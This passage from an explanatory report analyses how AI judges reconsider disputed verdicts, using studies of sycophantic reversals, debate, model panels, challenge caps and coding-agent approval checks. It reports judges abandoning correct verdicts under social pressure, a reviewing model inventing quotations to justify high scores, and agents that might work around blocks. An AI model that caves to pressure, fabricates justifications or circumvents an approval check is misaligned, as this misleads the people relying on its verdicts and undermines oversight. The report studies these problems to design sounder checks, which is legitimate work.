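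*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a misreading. The task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. A small judge without tools, Qwen3-8B, counted 23 Os in one response and 20 in the other, and chose the second because it supposedly had more. A judge that ran a few lines of code counted 58 and 60, found that only the first response was entirely in capitals, and chose that one.

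Access to a tool doesn't guarantee better verdicts. When Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B run code without further training, its average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored responses one at a time, and hardly changed when it compared them in pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained 3 to 5 points from the same kind of tool. Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to use code, rewarding it for matching known correct verdicts, and it reached 70–71% on single responses and 73–76% on pairs. A version trained on the same data without the tool did worse on reasoning but slightly better on chat and safety, where there is less to calculate.

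The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) cites work in which running the code raised a judge's agreement with the correct verdicts from under 42% to about 72%. These results concern first verdicts, but a test result should be at least as useful when a judge reopens a verdict, since it doesn't depend on how the judge first read the work.

### Answering before looking

When no tool is available, a judge can still avoid some repeated errors by working out its own answer before reading the disputed one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics, training a small Qwen3 model to write answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

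Zhou then told the judge to recompute each answer independently and reject it if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. It could see the answer it was grading in both cases. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so in the first case it mostly wasn't using an ability it had.

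Asking other models was much less effective. A larger Qwen model accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of judges from three companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% in one training run and 65% on average across three runs. Training had made these errors unusually persuasive, but the original judge had accepted 65% of wrong answers even before training.

Having a judge solve the problem before it grades an answer works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse, because the smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires an answer that the judge can compare exactly, such as a number. Two sound proofs of the same statement may have nothing in common, so a judge can't reject a proof just because it differs from the judge's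 own.

### Checking a specific allegation

An objection to a proof usually disputes one step, and the grader can answer a question about that step before it reads the objection. For the flawed proof, the operator could first ask which numbers below 50 are divisible by both 4 and 6. A grader that has listed 12, 24, 36 and 48 will have difficulty accepting that all such numbers are divisible by 24. For the sound proof, the same question about 2 and 3 gives the multiples of 6, which supports the objection. Zhou didn't test this on disputed steps, but the principle is the same and the calculation is small.

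If Kamoi and colleagues are right that finding the error is the hard part, a judge that can't find a mistake in its verdict may still recognise it when somebody points it out. But a false allegation also gives the judge a conclusion to agree with, as a wrong answer did for Zhou's judge. Asking the judge to work out the disputed step first keeps most of the benefit, because this directs the judge to the possible error without suggesting a conclusion.

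### Training a judge on its own reviews

Developers can also use a judge's reviews of its own work to train it. In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) did this with a judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric. For each case, the judge writes eight assessments, each with reasons and a yes or no for every criterion. A copy of the judge then scores each assessment from 0 to 4 for correct decisions and clear reasoning. Training makes the judge more likely to write assessments like those that scored above the average of the eight. After every training step, the copy is updated to match the judge.

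The training signal therefore comes entirely from the model itself. People contributed only by verifying the labels on a separate set of 100 cases, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training. The judge makes a second pass only during training. In use, it gives one verdict and doesn't revise it.

At the chosen stopping point, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge's accuracy had risen from 60.8% to 73.7% on difficult criteria from the verified cases, and from 82.5% to 85.9% on medical conversations from HealthBench. With more training, it rose to 75.9% on the verified cases but fell to 82.9% on HealthBench.

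An early design failed because the two passes were too similar. The reviewing copy also answered yes or no to each question, so training that made the judge say "yes" more often made its copy do the same. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. Changing the copy's output to a score from 0 to 4 prevented this, and accuracy rose from 72% to 79% over the same period.

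A different output format can't correct a misunderstanding that both passes share. Suppose the judge assesses the sound proof that 6 divides n³ − n. Six of its eight assessments reject the proof because the even number and the multiple of 3 might be the same number, and two correctly accept it. If the copy makes the same mistake, it might give the six wrong assessments a 4 and the two right ones a 1. The average is 3.25, so training would reward the mistake, penalise the correct reasoning, and lead the judge to make the mistake more often. If all eight assessments were wrong and received the same score, training would neither reinforce nor correct the mistake. The rewards wouldn't expose the mistake in either case.

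Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased checker could give high scores to flawed reasoning. They saw signs of this late in training, when the copy became too lenient and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score. Even at its best, its score matched the score implied by the verified labels only 48% of the time. That was still accurate enough to improve the judge, because training needs only a rough ranking of the eight assessments.

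Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge's updated copy works better as a checker than a larger outside model, but their results are mixed. The judge trained with the outside checker did better on two of the four tests and worse on the other two, including HealthBench, where it scored 79.8%. The outside checker was also a Qwen model, so it may have made some of the same mistakes as the judge.

The verified cases are the main protection against shared errors because their labels don't depend on the model's own reading, but they contain only about 250 criteria. If the judge and its copy both misread a kind of criterion that isn't among them, training could make the error more common while every figure the researchers monitored improved.

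## When accepting reversals makes a judge more accurate

A judge that is bad at finding its own mistakes can still become more accurate when people dispute its verdicts, if enough of the disputed verdicts are wrong. The share that must be wrong depends on how often the judge reverses correct verdicts and how often it corrects wrong ones.

Let a be the share of disputed verdicts that are right, c the chance that the judge reverses a right verdict, and w the chance that it corrects a wrong one. With a yes/no verdict, a right verdict stays right only if the judge keeps it, and a wrong one becomes right only if the judge reverses it. Therefore

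accuracy after = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

The change from the starting accuracy is (1 − a)w − ac, the share of verdicts corrected minus the share corrupted. It is positive when

a < w ÷ (w + c)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. If the disputed verdicts are right more often than that, reopening them lowers the judge's accuracy. A judge that reverses right and wrong verdicts at the same rate has a break-even accuracy of 50%.

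*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) divided revision into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) state that reversals raise accuracy when w ÷ c exceeds a ÷ (1 − a), where w is the share of wrong verdicts the judge reverses, c is the share of right verdicts it reverses, and a is the share of disputed verdicts that were right before any reversal. When 90% of the disputed verdicts are right, the judge must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong one as a right one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, adds that w can't exceed 100%, so at 95% accuracy, a judge that reverses more than one in 19 of its right verdicts will lose accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

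This is Bayes' rule again, with the judge's reversal as the evidence and w ÷ c as its likelihood ratio.

### Two studies of disputed answers

For the full rebuttals in Kim and Khashabi's test, c was 45.2% and w was 66.4%. The break-even accuracy is 66.4 ÷ (66.4 + 45.2), or about 59.5%. It ranged from 53% for Llama 3.3 70B to 70% for GPT-4.1 mini.

About half of the first answers in that test were right, so the rebuttals raised accuracy. The table shows how the same rates would affect accuracy if 90% of the first answers had been right.

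| How the model met the opposing answer | Break-even accuracy | Change if 50% are right | Change if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 64% | +12 points | −22 points |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 59.5% | +11 points | −34 points |
| Rebuttal giving only the answer | 66% | +8 points | −12 points |
| "The answer should be C." | 55% | +9 points | −59 points |

Kim and Khashabi rank the formats by w − c, which puts the side-by-side comparison first. That ranking is correct when half of the disputed answers are right. When 90% are right, the bare answer lowers accuracy the least, mainly because the models rarely change their answers in response to it.

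For Dutta and Moharir's judges, with human preferences as the standard, a was 68%, c was 45% and w was 54%. The break-even accuracy is about 54.5%, well below 68%, so accuracy falls:

0.68 × 0.55 + 0.32 × 0.54 ≈ 55%

Those judges would have ended near 55% from almost any starting accuracy. Accuracy after the challenge can also be written as w + a(1 − c − w), and here c and w add up to almost exactly 1, so a has almost no effect. The final verdict was about as likely to be right after a wrong first verdict as after a right one, which means the challenge removed almost all of the first verdict's contribution to accuracy.

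Repeated reconsideration has a similar effect even when c and w are small. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if c and w stay the same in every round, accuracy converges to the break-even accuracy, w ÷ (w + c), whatever its starting value. When the researchers asked eight models the same questions again for five rounds, accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. Nobody objected to the models' answers in those tests, however, and a judge under pressure may settle on one verdict or keep switching.

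### Why most reversals can be corrupting

By Dutta and Moharir's figures, the judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. Because 68 of every 100 verdicts were right to begin with, the reversals corrected only about 17 verdicts and made about 31 right ones wrong, which is 64% of all reversals.

With yes/no verdicts, accuracy falls whenever most reversals are corrupting, but a judge with mostly corrupting reversals may still be able to tell good objections from bad ones. If a judge reversed verdicts at random, the corrupting share of its reversals would be about a, the share of its verdicts that were right. Here a is 68%, so a corrupting share of 64% suggests that the judge does slightly better than chance. A judge whose disputed verdicts are 90% right, and which is five times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one, would also have 64% corrupting reversals,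 even though it is far better at telling good objections from bad ones.

The same caution applies to *Jagged Judges*, which found that most reversals were corrupting and concluded that sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment. Suppose 60% of a judge's yes/no reversals are corrupting. If 80% of its original verdicts were right, it was 2.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. If only 50% were right, it was 1.5 times as likely to reverse a right verdict as a wrong one. Low initial accuracy is quite possible because the items were borderline, so the conclusion may be correct.

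Comparing the error rate among reversals with the overall error rate avoids this problem. The judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) sometimes changed their answers when only the presentation of the question changed. On three datasets, wrong answers were 1.6, 2.8 and 5.4 times as common among the changed answers as among all answers.

### Nine models and a specialist who disagrees

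Tang and Lin measured both rates on yes/no questions about medicine, science and law. Each question came with an excerpt containing the evidence. After a model answered, the researchers told it that another assistant, specialized in the subject, had given the opposite answer without offering reasons. The first five models in the table answered 1,989 questions, and the last four answered 250 with somewhat different prompts. The break-even figures use unrounded rates.

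| Model | Right at first (a) | Right answers reversed (c) | Wrong answers corrected (w) | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 63% | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 53% | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 69% | −6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 80% | −2.3 points |
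| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 85% | −1.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 64% | −8.8 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 69% | −4.8 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 75% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 92% | +0.4 points |

All nine models were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one, but eight lost accuracy. Only Claude Opus 4.8 started below its break-even accuracy, and that result rests on seven reversals, four that corrected a wrong answer and three that abandoned a right one. Its rates of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones were each unchanged when the researchers simply asked it to reconsider, so the gain can't be attributed to the specialist's disagreement.

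Giving the specialist an argument didn't solve the problem. In a separate test that included reasons, GPT-4o mini corrected 70% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. Those rates raised its break-even accuracy to about 72%, but 91.8% of its first answers had been right, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

Telling the models to change their answer only if the excerpt supported the change worked better. Across three models on a subset of the questions, changes from right to wrong fell from 171 to 76, while changes from wrong to right rose from 39 to 45. The models still made more harmful changes than helpful ones, and the instruction helped less when the specialist gave reasons.

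### Who objects

The a in the formula is the accuracy of the disputed verdicts, which can be very different from the judge's overall accuracy. Let q be the overall accuracy, r the chance that someone disputes a right verdict, and s the chance that someone disputes a wrong one. Then

a ÷ (1 − a) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × (r ÷ s)

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) use the same two chances in their formulas for automatic correction, where a program decides which answers to reopen.

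Take a judge that picks the better of two outputs and is right 90% of the time. If the loser always objects, r and s are both 100%, so a is 90%. With the rates from Kim and Khashabi's full rebuttals, accuracy drops to

0.9 × 0.548 + 0.1 × 0.664 ≈ 56%

Now suppose the losers can't object, but an independent checker that is also right 90% of the time objects whenever it disagrees. Out of 100 verdicts, it disputes nine of the 90 right ones and nine of the ten wrong ones, so a is 50%. Accuracy on those 18 verdicts rises from 50% to

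0.5 × 0.548 + 0.5 × 0.664 ≈ 61%

The judge never reopens the other 82 verdicts, 81 of which are right, so its overall accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%. The same tendency to reverse verdicts raises accuracy by 2 points here but lowers it by 34 points in the other case.

These figures are illustrative, since the rates come from multiple-choice questions and the calculation assumes that they are the same whoever objects. The checker's advantage doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. When a is 50%, reopening helps any judge that is more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one. With the rebuttal rates, a checker would need to be right about 86% of the time before its objections to this judge did more good than harm.

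Pass/fail verdicts add a complication, because objections usually come only from authors whose work failed. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good, and the judge is right about 90% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. It fails nine good outputs and nine bad ones, so only half of its fail verdicts are right, and letting every failed author object could make its verdicts more accurate. If 90 of the 100 outputs are bad, it fails 81 bad outputs and one good one, so almost 99% of its fail verdicts are right, and the same policy would make its verdicts much less accurate.

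An operator can choose which verdicts a judge reconsiders even when nobody has objected to them. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) trained programs to predict from a model's first answer whether a second attempt would help. With Qwen2.5 7B on yes/no reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer, and 86.0% when it revised only the answers the program selected. With Qwen3-Coder 30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the program left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. A useful program must predict which revisions will succeed rather than which answers are wrong.

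### Rates measured in one setting

Changing who objects can change c and w as well as a. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's solutions. Llama 3.2 gave up 27% of its right answers and corrected 40% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Mistral gave up 6% and corrected 80%, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Llama had started above its break-even accuracy of 59%, while Mistral had started below its break-even accuracy of 93%.

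The mix of easy and hard cases also matters. Reitich used rates from one set of problems to predict accuracy on another. In one pairing, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when both sets had the same mix of difficulty, and by 7.1 when the new set contained only one difficulty level. An independent checker mostly disputes hard cases, so rates from a random sample of verdicts may not hold for the verdicts it disputes.

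A more accurate judge may also correct a smaller share of its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time corrected only 16.7% of its mistakes, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model, both of which were less accurate. As a judge improves, a rises and w may fall, and both changes make reopening its verdicts less worthwhile.

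### When the two errors have different costs

So far, a wrong pass and a wrong fail have counted equally. Let P be the cost of wrongly passing an output, F the cost of wrongly failing one, and S the cost of changing a recorded verdict. Suppose a judge has recorded a fail that is wrong with probability p, given all the evidence. Keeping it costs pF on average, while reversing it costs (1 − p)P + S. The judge should reverse when

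p > (P + S) ÷ (P + F)

For a recorded pass, the threshold is (F + S) ÷ (P + F). If the two errors are equally bad, both expressions reduce to the earlier formula for courts.

A judge that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions might assign a loss of 9 to allowing a harmful action, 1 to blocking a harmless one, and 0.2 to changing a decision. It should then lift a block only if it is more than 92% sure that the block is wrong. If the agent hasn't acted yet, the judge should withdraw an approval when the chance that the approval is wrong exceeds 12%.

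Suppose an objection raises the chance that a block is wrong to 80%. Keeping the block costs 0.8 on average and lifting it costs 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 = 2, so the block should stay for now. But the judge could also try the action in a sandbox, using a test that is right 95% of the time whether the action is harmless or harmful. The test will report "harmless" with probability 77%. The block would then be almost 99% likely to be wrong, and the judge should lift it. If the test reports "harmful", the judge should keep the block. The expected cost of this plan is

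0.01 × 9 + 0.77 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.28

Here 0.01 is the chance that the judge lifts a correct block, 0.77 is the chance that it lifts any block, and 0.04 is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The test saves about 0.52 units, so it is worth running if the loss from running it is smaller than that. Further evidence has value only if some possible result would change the decision. A test that was right only 70% of the time would therefore be worthless, because even a "harmless" result would leave the chance that the block is wrong at 90%, still below the threshold.

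Many judges don't produce reliable probabilities, but an operator can put the same costs into the break-even formula. Reopening disputed fails lowers the total cost when

a < w(F − S) ÷ [w(F − S) + c(P + S)]

With the rebuttal rates and costs above, reopening disputed blocks is worthwhile only if fewer than about 11% of those blocks are right. For disputed approvals, where P and F swap places, reopening is worthwhile if fewer than about 92% are right. A judge that is better at separating good objections from bad ones can reopen verdicts even when a larger share of them are right. The second look in Claude Code's approval check overturned roughly 95% of wrongful blocks and 4% of correct ones. With the same costs, it would be worthwhile even if up to two thirds of the blocks were right.

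If each reconsideration has a fixed downside, such as the computing time it uses, the operator subtracts that from the top of the fraction. Zhang proposes a similar formula with weights for corruptions and computing, but tests only the case where a corruption does as much harm as a correction does good and computing has zero weight. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers and corrupted 44 right ones when it revised every answer. That is a large net gain at equal weights, but it would be a net loss if each corruption did more than about 8.7 times as much harm as a correction did good. For OLMo 3.1 32B on reading questions, with 96 corrections and 40 corruptions, the limit is 2.4.

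The operator also needs separate values of c and w for passes and fails. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to inspect an agent's work and a false note saying that an expert had already judged the work a success or a failure. On four of five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, notes claiming success overturned more. A judge that approves code repairs could therefore be most easily misled into accepting a faulty repair, the more harmful error, and a single average reversal rate would hide this.

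## Procedures for reconsidering a verdict

An operator who can't make a judge more accurate can still change how it reconsiders. Five procedures are available, and they can be combined.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh judge | The task, output, rubric and both positions, with no sign of which was the verdict | A new verdict | Tests on exam questions |
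| Panel of different models | The same material, sent to each model separately | A vote and its margin | Tests with mixed results |
| Named-error rule | The verdict, its reasons and the objection | A reversal that identifies the error, or the old verdict | A proposal, with a small test of a looser rule |
| Cap on challenges | A count of challenges or refusals so far | A final verdict or a referral | In use in coding agents, without figures for its effect on accuracy |
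| Referral to a human | A case that split the panel | The human's verdict | A proposal, with tests of its parts only |

### A fresh judge

In Kim and Khashabi's test, models were better at telling good objections from bad ones when shown both positions side by side, as a fresh judge would be, but they still gave up almost a third of their right answers.

A judge can do worse if it sees too much or too little. When Anthropic built Claude Code's approval check, it found that including the agent's messages and tool results made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The check missed the fewest of these when it saw only the agent's commands, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages as well. A fresh grader likewise needs the task, the work and the claims in dispute, but not the conversation in which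 someone argued about them.

A fresh judge may also use different criteria from the first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges shift their criteria from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question is the same. Having the judge write one rubric per question and reuse it reduced these shifts substantially. If the operator doesn't give the fresh judge the original rubric, a reversal may reflect different criteria rather than a mistake in the first verdict.

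A new copy of the same model starts without the original judge's context, but it will share that judge's consistent errors and may still favour whichever position comes first.

### Arguments from both sides

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

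The early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. They found that when the judge could see the whole problem, debate gave smaller gains over a single adviser and no consistent gain over letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking.

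Hearing both sides can make a judge more accurate where pressure from one side would make it less accurate, because the confidence of each side offsets that of the other. Suppose an argument gets 3 points of persuasiveness for sounding confident and 1 more for being correct, and a judge reverses its verdict when an unopposed objection scores above 2. The judge will then reverse after every confident objection, correct or not. If another model defends the verdict just as confidently and the judge picks the stronger case, the 3s cancel out and the correct side wins by 1. The second side can also supply facts the first left out, such as the number 12 in the dispute over the flawed proof. Debate stops helping if the wrong side is easier to argue or the judge can't recognize the correct argument.

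*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with this adviser than with a debate. When the judges were human, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied something closer to reopening a verdict. Judges chose between two claims about a little-known scientific development. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose again.

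| Judge | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 72.3% → 47.5% |

The contrast between people and models is less clear than the title suggests. People started at 41% accuracy, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Most of the AI judges started above 84%, where a reversal is much more likely to do harm. In another version, the researchers told the AI judges to believe a true account of the topic half the time and a false one otherwise, which put their starting accuracy near 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three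 other commercial models hardly changed.

One of those three, Claude Sonnet 4, favored the account it had started with even more after a debate, whether that account was true or false. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it had started with the true account and fell from 13% to 8% when it had started with the false one. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% after a true start and raising it from 11% to 21% after a false one.

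### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used a different kind of debate, in which one model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Since the critic doesn't have to object, its objection is evidence in a way that an author's complaint about a bad mark usually isn't.

The table shows how much the critic added compared with hearing only from the solution's author. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was right.

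| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
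| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. Still, the results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on a critic, operators should measure whether it tells right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does, and whether the judge tests its criticism.

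In the successful pairings, the critic reduced approvals of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct ones stayed about the same. Adding a second advocate instead of a critic gave no significant improvement on the programming tasks.

### Panels and split votes

A panel of different models should make fewer shared errors than several copies of one model. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of panel on debates that the judges had read. When the judges discussed the case, panels of seven drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers also gave the judges on the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imagine, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

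Discussion among copies of the same model mostly produced conformity. In the seven-copy panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% even in panels that started with a correct majority. An operator should have copies of a single model vote separately, without discussion. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any of the designs.

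People also did best by voting. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

A split vote is also a sensible trigger for sending a case to a human, because the size of the majority in the Meta study predicted which verdicts would later be reversed under pressure. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they will all be right on 51.2% of cases, all be wrong on 0.8%, and split on the other 48%.

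On the split cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Referral therefore helps only if the human is right more than 80% of the time on those cases, which are likely to be the hard ones. Overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 94.4% if the human is right on 90% of them, but falls to 87.2% if the human is right on 75%. If the judges share errors, more of their mistakes will be unanimous and so won't be referred to the human.

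Human reviewers also tire. In Anthropic's trial, testers stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. A procedure that refers nearly half of all cases to human reviewers could wear them out.

### Naming the error before reversing

Dutta and Moharir propose that a judge should have to identify a substantive error in its evaluation before changing its preference. They list this as future work, along with using mixed panels and keeping first and revised judgments separate.

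The closest test, in *Room to Reconsider* (2026), used a much looser rule: a small model, Qwen3-4B, was told not to change its answer without a reason. The instruction had no measurable effect. With it, the model gave up right answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% without it, and corrected wrong ones 14.2% of the time, compared with 13.4%. Replies were limited to 96 tokens, which left little room to find a reason. When models had space to finish their reasoning, giving in and correcting errors became separate behaviours, and correction was the larger effect in most settings. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenges to their answers contained no information.

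Tang and Lin had more success when they told models to change an answer only if a supplied excerpt supported the change. That instruction gave the models something definite to check. A named-error rule should likewise require the judge to point to a line of the work, a clause of the rubric or a calculation, which a program or another model can verify. Without that check, a judge can satisfy the rule by inventing an error, as Shao and colleagues' verifier did.

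Requiring a judge to name an error before reversing a verdict can also make it too reluctant to reverse. A preference between two essays may be wrong without containing any single identifiable mistake. If the judge could reach the first verdict without naming an error, requiring one for a reversal protects the first verdict only because it came first. It is fairer to require reasons for both verdicts.

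### How many challenges to allow

A cap limits how often anyone can dispute the same verdict. If each bad objection independently has a 2% chance of success, a cap of three keeps the chance that at least one succeeds to about 6%.

In Dutta and Moharir's sequence of three challenges, 27 of the 59 verdicts changed at least once. Six changed after the first challenge and the other 21 only after a later one, so a cap of one challenge would have prevented those 21 from changing. The first challenge was the mildest, since it only expressed doubt, so a cap of one might do less against someone who opens with the strongest argument.

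A cap on exchanges can shut out a good argument that comes late. This mattered little in Elasky and colleagues' tests, where one critique produced all of the benefit and further rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. But their tasks had checkable answers, and a dispute over a long report might need more than one exchange.

### What happens after a coding agent is refused

Claude Code and Codex both cap the number of times an agent can be blocked. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the program if no user is available.

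If wrongful blocks were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three in a row would happen by chance about once in 16 million sequences. A run of three therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't or that the check keeps making the same mistake, and a person can help in either case.

OpenAI's reviewer also gives Codex its reasons for a denial, and Codex must then find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. If a review times out, Codex is told that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials, and sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

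Neither system prompts the agent to argue against a refusal. A safer action gets a separate verdict, so the original refusal can stand even if the agent finishes its task. This also means that the agent needs only one more attempt after most wrongful refusals.

Codex lets the user reopen a refusal, but the approval doesn't extend to similar actions later. The user is a better source than the agent because the verdict often depends on what the user wanted. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its check had let through, the check had usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. An explicit answer from the user is direct evidence on that point.

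### The verdict that no argument would change

A cap stops a dispute at an arbitrary point. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes stopping when no further argument would change the judge's mind. The proposal trains one model, the predictor, to estimate what a person will believe about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. It trains another, the adversary, to write the argument that will move this estimate furthest. The predictor revises its estimate after reading each new argument, and the process repeats until the estimate settles.

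The person then reads the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the predictor for estimates close to that final probability, and the adversary for how far each argument moved the estimate. Afterwards, developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor.

The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a claim turns out to be true and now costs 50 cents. A trader who can do something to raise the probability to 80% will buy before acting and expect to make 30 cents per contract. If the price doesn't move even with such traders in the market, it already reflects everything they could do. In Hubinger's version, the traders' actions are arguments and the price is a forecast of the person's belief.

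Suppose the predictor starts with a 50% estimate that the flawed proof for 24 should pass. The adversary gets the most reward by citing the number 12, which lowers the estimate to near zero. Nothing the adversary writes afterwards can raise it again, so a well-trained predictor should start near zero.

An opinion can be stable and still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones, and suggests letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself to expose lies. Both models must also optimize only for their next step, or the adversary could get more reward by releasing what it knows in small pieces.

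A commenter on the post objected that market making requires too much of the person. In a debate, the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, so the debaters can go straight to the point where they disagree. In market making, the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves. If each argument can add only two numbers, debaters can settle a dispute over the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten steps, while market making needs about a thousand. Hubinger replied that the person could rely on the predictor's totals for smaller groups of numbers. The commenter answered that on less orderly questions, two wrong predictions might support each other.

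The estimate may also never settle, because for every answer there may be something that would make the person doubt it. This would be a serious problem if the person were replaced by an AI judge that kept changing its answer, like the model that Felizzi and colleagues tested. Hubinger's post reports no experiments. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models that trade on claims until the price settles.

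### Training a judge to revise well

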